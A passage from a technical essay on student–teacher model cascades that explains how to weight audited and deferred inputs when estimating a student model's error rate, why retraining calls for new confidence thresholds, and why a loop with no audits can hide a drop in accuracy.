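Mixing deferred and audited inputs gives a misleading estimate of the student's error rate. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the student's own answers would have been wrong on 40% of the 100,000 deferred inputs. The amplified system has answered 109,000 inputs in all, and the student is wrong on 40,045 of them, or 37%, while its error rate over the full million is 4.45%.

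The correction is to weight each example by one divided by its probability of being sent to the amplified system:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{\ell_i}{q_i}$$

Here *N* is the total number of inputs, *S* is the set that the amplified system answered, ℓ is the student's loss (1 for an error and 0 otherwise) and *q* is the probability that an input is sent to the amplified system. Deferred inputs are always sent, so each counts once. Audited inputs have a 1% chance of being sent, so each counts 100 times. The estimate is 40,000 + 45 × 100 = 44,500 errors in a million inputs, which is exactly right in this example. Christiano's reward for rarely consulted overseers divides by ε for the same reason.

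Developers can use the same weights in training so that the next student learns from a representative mix of inputs instead of mostly hard ones. But if a system only defers and never audits, the inputs its student keeps have no chance of reaching the amplified system (*q* = 0), so weighting cannot correct for their absence from the training data.

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies how to choose the best of several options when people audit some of a model's scores. If the choice of what to audit depends on the scores and the analysis ignores this, in some cases even unlimited audits can lead to the wrong option.

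More labels can even make a wrong choice more likely, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*. They study how to choose between versions of a model using a few labelled inputs. Suppose the better version has a true advantage of Δ, the labelled inputs bias the comparison by *b*, and the difference on a single input has standard deviation σ. After *m* labels, the chance of choosing the worse version is about

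$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\Delta+b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a developer uses deferred inputs to compare a student with its retrained replacement. The old student is 2 points more accurate over all inputs, but the replacement scores 1 point higher on the deferred ones because it trained on similar questions. If the per-input difference in score has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5, the developer has a 58% chance of wrongly choosing the replacement after 100 labels and a 98% chance after 10,000.

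A drawback of weighting is that if one audited answer counts as much as 100 deferred ones, a single mistake by the amplified system can do 100 times as much damage in training. Developers could audit more often where they expect errors or where errors would be serious, provided they record the audit probability each time. An input with a 10% chance of an audit would then have a weight of only 10.

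### What retraining does to confidence

Each retrained student needs a new confidence threshold, because keeping the old one can lead to many more confident errors. Suppose half of the 100,000 deferred inputs are of one kind. Before retraining, the student was right on 60% of these and had 70% confidence. After training on the amplified system's answers, the student is right on 75% of them but has 95% confidence. If it still defers only below 90% confidence, it keeps all 50,000 and gets 12,500 wrong. The student then defers half as many inputs as before but makes nearly four times as many confident errors.

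Distilled students can copy a teacher's certainty without having the information behind it, so training on answers to hard questions could plausibly raise a student's confidence faster than its competence. It isn't clear how often this happens, and none of the work described above tested it directly with an amplified system as the teacher.

Inter-Cascade gives some indirect evidence, because Wu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed while the stored strategies accumulated. The weak model's confidence moved towards 90–100%. On MetaMath, the accuracy of the answers it kept rose from 56% to 71%, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. On the history questions, it kept more answers, but their accuracy stayed at about 75%.

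*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined how ordinary fine-tuning affects 12 measures of confidence, using six models and three tasks. It measured how much the average quality of the answers improves as the least confident ones are discarded, which is close to what a deferral rule needs. Fine-tuning reduced this improvement in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and increased it in 104.

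The even split may be partly an artefact. Token probability rises with confidence, while token entropy falls. In the detailed results, the two measures' scores always change by similar amounts in opposite directions, as they would if the researchers had counted high entropy as high confidence. But the scores for token probability alone also moved one way in 13 of 18 cases and the other way in five, often by a lot. A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence measure will work as well after fine-tuning as before.

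That comparison mostly concerns a model's first training on a task. Between the first and last passes through the training data, the measure got worse in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two changes were statistically significant. This result is more encouraging for a student that has already been through the loop once, although each new round would also bring new data.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than their base models, and attributed this to the additional training. But training can improve confidence estimates when that is its purpose. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), after models were trained to predict their own accuracy, their estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with their actual accuracy, up from 0.04 before training.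 This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the earlier estimates were stated in words and the later ones came from a probe.

The safest course is to choose a new threshold after every round, using both deferred inputs and correctly weighted audited inputs. Soiffer and colleagues cite frequent model updates as a reason to avoid trained routers, but their agreement threshold would also need checking after an update.

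One of Rida's tests shows how a loop without audits could go wrong. The task was to sort requests into 150 categories, again with a target of 95% agreement with Sonnet. After the second batch, the student seemed good enough to answer everything itself. By the end, it agreed with Sonnet on 95.2% of the inputs used for calibration, but on only 93.0% of fresh test inputs. In live use, a student that answers everything sends no more inputs to its teacher, so without an audit nobody would discover the shortfall.
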